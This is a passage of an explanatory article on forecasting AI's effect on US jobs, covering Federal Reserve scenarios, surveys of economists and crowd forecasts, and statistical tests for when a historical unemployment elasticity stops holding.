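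Adding steps to a forecast doesn't automatically make it more accurate. If a forecaster multiplies four estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.25 (1.5 raised to the power √4). If all four errors are in the same direction, the factor is about 5. Several steps are also poorly measured, because companies keep most data on AI use private and one AI system can do very different work in two firms.

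Language models may help forecast the steps that researchers can test in experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast 3,068 results from 39 economics papers, using the researchers' plans for each study. The models' forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no effect or using the average effect from other papers. A similar forecast could estimate how much an AI tool would speed up customer service before anyone ran the trial. It would be weaker evidence about national employment, which researchers can't test by randomly giving AI to half the economy.

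### Scenarios at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve has begun to use scenarios for AI. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, described three in a speech at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes the speech at length.

If workers and owners of capital share the gains from AI, economic growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains "close to full employment". If AI displaces many workers, growth is also high, but unemployment rises because those workers can't move easily into other jobs. If AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, the economy slows and there is "a more notable rise in unemployment". The economy eventually recovers, but without the productivity gains.

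No single elasticity with respect to productivity fits these scenarios. Growth is high both when workers share the gains and when AI displaces them, but of these two scenarios, only displacement raises unemployment. Unemployment also rises when AI falls short of expectations, although an elasticity of 0.3 would then predict almost no increase. The elasticity covers only AI's effect on demand for workers, so it omits the effects of an investment boom that collapses.

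Earlier technologies may also be a poor guide because AI seems to be changing how people innovate and how quickly, according to a speech by Warsh reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). If AI helps produce new ideas as well as goods, growth could stay far above its long-run average.

The scenarios are meant as illustrations, and press reports of the speech give no probabilities or unemployment figures for them. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Warsh said many other outcomes were possible, probably including the one that will prove most accurate. The conference informed a Federal Reserve task force on productivity and jobs, which has given no date for its findings, according to *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (EconoTimes,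 2026).

In *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*, Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026) collected 1,265 of the Federal Reserve's past scenarios. For meetings from 2000 until the pandemic, they checked whether the staff's main forecast or one of the alternatives came closest to actual GDP growth and inflation a year later. The main forecast was closest only 16 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for a random pick.

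This doesn't mean policymakers should have relied on one of the alternatives. With six alternatives, each would be closest about 14 percent of the time on average, and nobody knew beforehand which would be closest. The main forecast also did well in the calm years from 2012 to 2017.

The closest scenarios often described the right kind of event but not its size. One from June 2006 was called "Housing Slump", for example, but even the closest scenarios had large errors during the financial crisis and the pandemic. The test didn't cover unemployment, but it suggests the AI scenarios will be more useful for deciding which data to watch than for estimating how many people will lose their jobs.

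Adrian and colleagues propose assigning probabilities to scenarios by choosing weights that bring the weighted combination as close as possible to a separate probability forecast. Suppose forecasters see a 5 percent chance of unemployment above 10 percent, and one scenario always leads there while the others never do. That scenario's weight should then be about 5 percent. If no scenario leads there, the set is incomplete. They applied the method to December 2007 and found that the staff's scenarios covered only a limited part of the risk to growth. For AI, a suitable probability forecast can't be derived from history, so it would have to come from experts or a crowd.

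### What economists and crowds expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy in each case. Rapid progress meant that AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

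Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance on average. In that case, the median economist expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Economists were very unsure about the 2030 figure, with a median 10th percentile of 54.7 percent and a median 90th percentile of 62.3 percent, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. They also expected unemployment to rise from 4 to 6 percent and annual GDP growth to rise from 2.4 to 3.3 percent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

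The share of adults in work would fall from 60.1 percent (62.6 × 0.96) to 55.6 percent (59.1 × 0.94). About three quarters of that fall would come from people leaving the labour force, so a forecast of unemployment alone would miss most of it. Some of these people would leave anyway because the population is ageing.

These answers also imply a higher elasticity than the historical one. The share of adults in work would fall by about 1.6 percent a year while GDP growth rose by 0.9 points, so annual growth in output per worker would be about 2.5 points higher. Unemployment would therefore rise by 0.8 points for each point of extra productivity growth, compared with Goldman's 0.3. The figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that economists don't expect the historical relation to hold if AI advances very quickly.

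Karger and colleagues surveyed experts and found that they disagreed less about how fast AI would improve than about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so better forecasts of AI capability would settle only a small part of the disagreement. Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed the survey, although adjusting the economists' answers for experience and location changed the results very little. Nobody can check the forecasts for 2030 yet.

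Anyone can contribute to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, an online collection of forecasts that changes as people update their predictions. In early December 2026, its median forecasts for total US employment, compared with 2025, were:

| Year | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2027 | +1% |
| 2030 | −0.5% |
| 2035 | −4% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow about 3 percent over the decade. If employment would otherwise grow evenly at that pace, the Metaculus forecast is about 2 percent below this baseline in 2030 and 7 percent below it in 2035. Most of the gap opens after 2030, whereas a fixed elasticity multiplied by a steady productivity gain would spread the losses evenly.

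AI may not account for the whole gap, because forecasters also allow for recessions and other events. To separate these causes, Metaculus has asked what would happen if AI stopped improving or if the economy kept growing, but it has not yet published the comparison. Its past forecasts have been well calibrated, meaning events given a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time. Most of those questions covered shorter periods, so that record is weaker evidence of how accurate a forecast for 2035 will be.

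### When to discard the old elasticity

Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that a model is unsound. If a model is sound, its error for the next quarter is about equally likely to be positive or negative, so six errors in a row would have the same sign only about 3 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). The test works less well for forecasts a year ahead, because one bad quarter affects several of them.

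The size of the errors also matters. In the worked example, the harmful break puts unemployment 2.4 points above the forecast from the single elasticity after three years. If that gap opens evenly, it is 0.8 points after one year and 1.6 after two, when ordinary errors are typically 0.5 and 0.7. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of a break by:

e^(gap² / (2 × typical error²))

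The formula applies when the actual error equals the gap that a break would produce. An error of 0.8 points after one year multiplies the odds by 3.6, which raises the probability of a harmful break from 10 to 29 percent. An error of 1.6 points after two years raises it to 59 percent. A recession could cause the same errors, so the forecaster would still need to compare occupations with and without heavy AI use that are similarly sensitive to the business cycle.

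Faster adoption is an earlier sign, but it doesn't show on its own that the elasticity is unreliable. Metaculus reports that only 15 percent of US workers used AI daily in May 2026. If the forecaster had assumed adoption would take ten years and it were on course to take five, annual productivity gains would be larger, but the elasticity already allows for that. It becomes unreliable if displaced workers also take longer to find jobs, as in Levy Yeyati's model.

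If many workers displaced by AI in 2027 were still out of work more than two years later, that would be the most direct evidence against the Goldman rule's assumption that the effect fades. The national unemployment rate might not show this, because some of them would have stopped looking for work and would no longer be counted as unemployed. A forecaster would need records that follow the same people over time.

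The old elasticity of 0.3 could also prove too high. It would look that way if AI raised productivity growth by 2 percentage points for several years and unemployment stayed near 4 percent after allowing for other causes. This has hardly been tested yet, since US productivity growth, as Warsh said in November, "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside".
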